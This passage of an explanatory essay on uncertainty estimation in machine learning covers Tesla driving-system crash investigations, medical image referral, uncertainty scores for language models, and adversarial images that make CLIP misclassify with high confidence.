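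The side of the trailer in the crash was arguably an unfamiliar input, since the camera system had learned from rear views. But a system can attach an uncertainty score only to a prediction it makes, and the records contain no prediction about the truck. A different design could have scored every region of the scene and given the trailer a flat Dirichlet. The car would then have needed a rule for responding to that uncertainty, and NHTSA notes that manufacturers designed these classifiers to avoid braking without cause. The crash is therefore a good example of an input outside a system's competence, but weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate would have prevented it.

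The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB counted Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed this overreliance.

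### What regulators ask of driving systems

The NTSB built its recommendations around the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather and speed. Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic doesn't cross, but the software allowed it elsewhere. The NTSB asked manufacturers to add safeguards that restrict such systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that they had.

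A car can enforce part of this with a map and a satellite position, without estimating uncertainty. However, Tesla's software classified the road in Williston as "preferred" and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there, so a map-based limit would have needed stricter categories.

The NTSB cannot enforce these recommendations. NHTSA only listed restrictions on unsuitable roads among the things designers should consider, and it closed its investigation without identifying a defect. Both agencies addressed conditions that a person can specify in advance, such as roads and weather. A list of them doesn't cover a strange object on a permitted road, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have to help there.

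A more recent investigation is more relevant because it concerns whether a system can detect that its own input has become unreliable. Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system has software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents in sun glare, fog or dust, including the death of a pedestrian, in which this software did not detect the problem in time. Tesla released an update, but investigators found that it would have affected only three of the nine. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to its highest level of investigation. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that engineers are examining whether drivers get the alert early enough to respond.

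The right response to fog depends on the shape of the Dirichlet. If the training data contain plenty of fog, a dim object ahead is ambiguous, and the car needs another kind of sensor or a lower speed. Jalopnik argues for radar, which fog hardly affects and which Tesla stopped using in 2021. If the training data contain little fog, the developer also needs to collect more foggy data. In both cases the car should slow down or hand over control early, because a correct uncertainty score is of little use if it arrives a second before the crash.

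Sometimes detecting an object matters more than classifying it. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. According to *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the system identified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A car should avoid hitting any of these, so there was reason to slow down before the system could settle on a class.

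### Evidence from medicine

In medicine, the thyroid ultrasound study and Toure and Stephens' retina study both use an epistemic score only to decide which images to refer to a doctor. They don't send ambiguous images for a different type of scan and unfamiliar ones to a data-collection programme, so they don't test whether matching each Dirichlet shape to its own action improves care. The improvement in the retina study probably came partly from scoring each disease grade separately, which a hospital can do without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The retina images also already had grades, so the result doesn't show that doctors' decisions improved.

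### Ambiguous questions and unknown answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, much as a classifier does for its classes. But Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the possible answers don't form a fixed list, and that the model computes a new distribution for each token. An uncertainty score for a whole answer therefore has to combine information from many steps.

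In question answering, data uncertainty arises when a question has several valid answers or an unclear meaning, and epistemic uncertainty, the counterpart of distributional uncertainty, arises when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The answer depends on the country, so a model that knows every release date should ask which country the user means. Clarification wouldn't help with a question about an obscure person's birthday, so the model should look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. In both cases the model might spread its probability over several dates, so total uncertainty might not distinguish them.

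Ambiguity of this kind is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. They also cite a test of how well models spot ambiguous questions. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some researchers apply the Dirichlet directly to tokens. LogTokU, a method from 2025, treats the logits of a language model as the parameters of a Dirichlet. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, adapt the idea to commercial models that return only text:

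1. They put many prompts to the commercial model several times each and keep the answers that agree best with one another.
2. They train a small proxy model to imitate those answers, while a second network tries to tell the imitations from the originals.
3. To assess a new answer, they run it through the proxy and take the K largest logits at each token. A ReLU function turns these into the parameters α.
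4. For each token they compute the expected data uncertainty and an epistemic score, K/(α₀ + K).
5. They multiply the two scores and average the products over the least reliable tokens.

A proxy about 1% of the target's size was enough. On question-answering tests, the method improved the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 18.2% on average over the strongest competing methods that also had access only to text.

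The epistemic score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training does not determine. With K = 3, logits of (10, 8, 8) and (20, 18, 18) give the same token probabilities but epistemic scores of 0.10 and 0.05.

Multiplying the scores can also make an unreliable answer look reliable. Cui and colleagues' example of an unreliable answer is a token with high epistemic and low data uncertainty, but the low data uncertainty pulls the product down. In the extreme case, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a data uncertainty of zero, so the token counts as perfectly reliable despite having almost no evidence behind it. The good test results suggest that such cases are rare, but the tests measure only whether the combined score finds wrong answers. That score can't help a system choose between asking a question and abstaining.

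Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement, without a Dirichlet. Some systems already run small "draft" models that propose the next tokens for a large model to check, which speeds up writing. If q₁ to q_M are the drafts' predictions, q̄ is their average and p is the average prediction of plausible versions of the large model, the estimate is

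$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(q_m\,\|\,p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(q_m\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{distance from the large model}}$$

Computing p exactly would require running many large models, so Park and colleagues train one more small model to approximate it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method reduced estimation error by up to 37% compared with other approaches. It detected wrong answers about as well as a method that runs the large model repeatedly, but needed little extra computation.

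The second term can mislead because it can be the same whether the drafts disagree or make the same error. Suppose p is (0.5, 0.5). If one draft predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the estimate is 0.368, all of it from disagreement. If both predict (0.9, 0.1), the estimate is again 0.368, but the drafts agree and both fail to imitate the large model. The "true" uncertainty in the experiment is also artificial. Park and colleagues produced it by adding random noise to the large model's parameters, so more noise would have meant more uncertainty.

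### Does the split suit a model that can ask questions?

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down once a system can interact with its user. In the film question, if the conversation is fixed, no amount of training data reveals which country the user has in mind, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model can ask, one reply removes the uncertainty, so it is epistemic. It becomes aleatoric again when the model stops asking, and epistemic again if the model generates another question.

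They propose research on three topics in place of the split. The first is underspecification, which covers missing information and doubt about what task the user wants done. The second is interactive learning, in which the model asks for information to solve the current problem, whereas in active learning a developer collects labels to improve the model for future inputs. The third is the wording of answers, since a model can explain which possibilities remain and what would decide between them. Users given only a number may blindly trust a confident answer.

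Asking the user a question also has drawbacks. The user may lose patience or not know the answer, and the model may ask only because similar conversations in its training data contained a question. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest estimating how much each possible question would reduce the uncertainty, which is what mutual information is used for in active learning.

They also concede that the split remains useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, and that a numerical threshold is simpler when one automated system passes its uncertainty to another. Their objection is strongest against the labels "reducible" and "irreducible". Even if they are right, a system still has to work out who or what could supply the missing information, and a score that only separates ambiguity from ignorance gives part of that answer. The system should ask the user if the user could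 supply it, search if a document could, and abstain or set out the alternatives if neither could.

### A confident corner on an unfamiliar input

The system can take these actions only if it detects a problem. If the network gives an unfamiliar input a Dirichlet distribution with a sharp peak in one corner, the system acts on the predicted label. In the example with 1,000 flagged inputs, even perfectly separating the two kinds of uncertainty would miss any unfamiliar inputs that were never flagged.

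An attacker can produce this failure deliberately. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Tiny changes to images made CLIP misclassify them, and it was often more certain about the altered images than about the originals. A system that used CLIP's uncertainty to screen for attacks would let many of the altered images through.

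Their remedy is to convert CLIP's outputs into Dirichlet parameters and train the model so that an altered image keeps a similar Dirichlet to the original, including its precision. This significantly improved the uncertainty estimates under attack across 16 sets of images, and the model stayed accurate on unaltered images. However, the precision is useful only for comparing images, not as an amount of evidence. In their formula, a class whose description has zero similarity to the image gets a parameter of e^(1/0.07), or about 1.6 million. An image unrelated to all ten classes would therefore have a precision of about 16 million, which would wrongly suggest great certainty about the label probabilities.

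A warning system that usually works may also make people less careful. The NTSB notes that people are poor at monitoring automation, and the driver in Williston relied on his car too much. A driver who expects an alert when the cameras can't see may assume, when no alert comes, that the cameras can see.

Safeguards against confident mistakes must not depend on the network's own confidence. Developers can limit where the system operates, or add a second sensor and have the system act when the two disagree. The 2016 Tesla had radar, but its brakes required both sensors to agree. Developers can also have people label a random sample of the confident predictions. If 1% of those predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Labeling only the most uncertain inputs would miss these mistakes.
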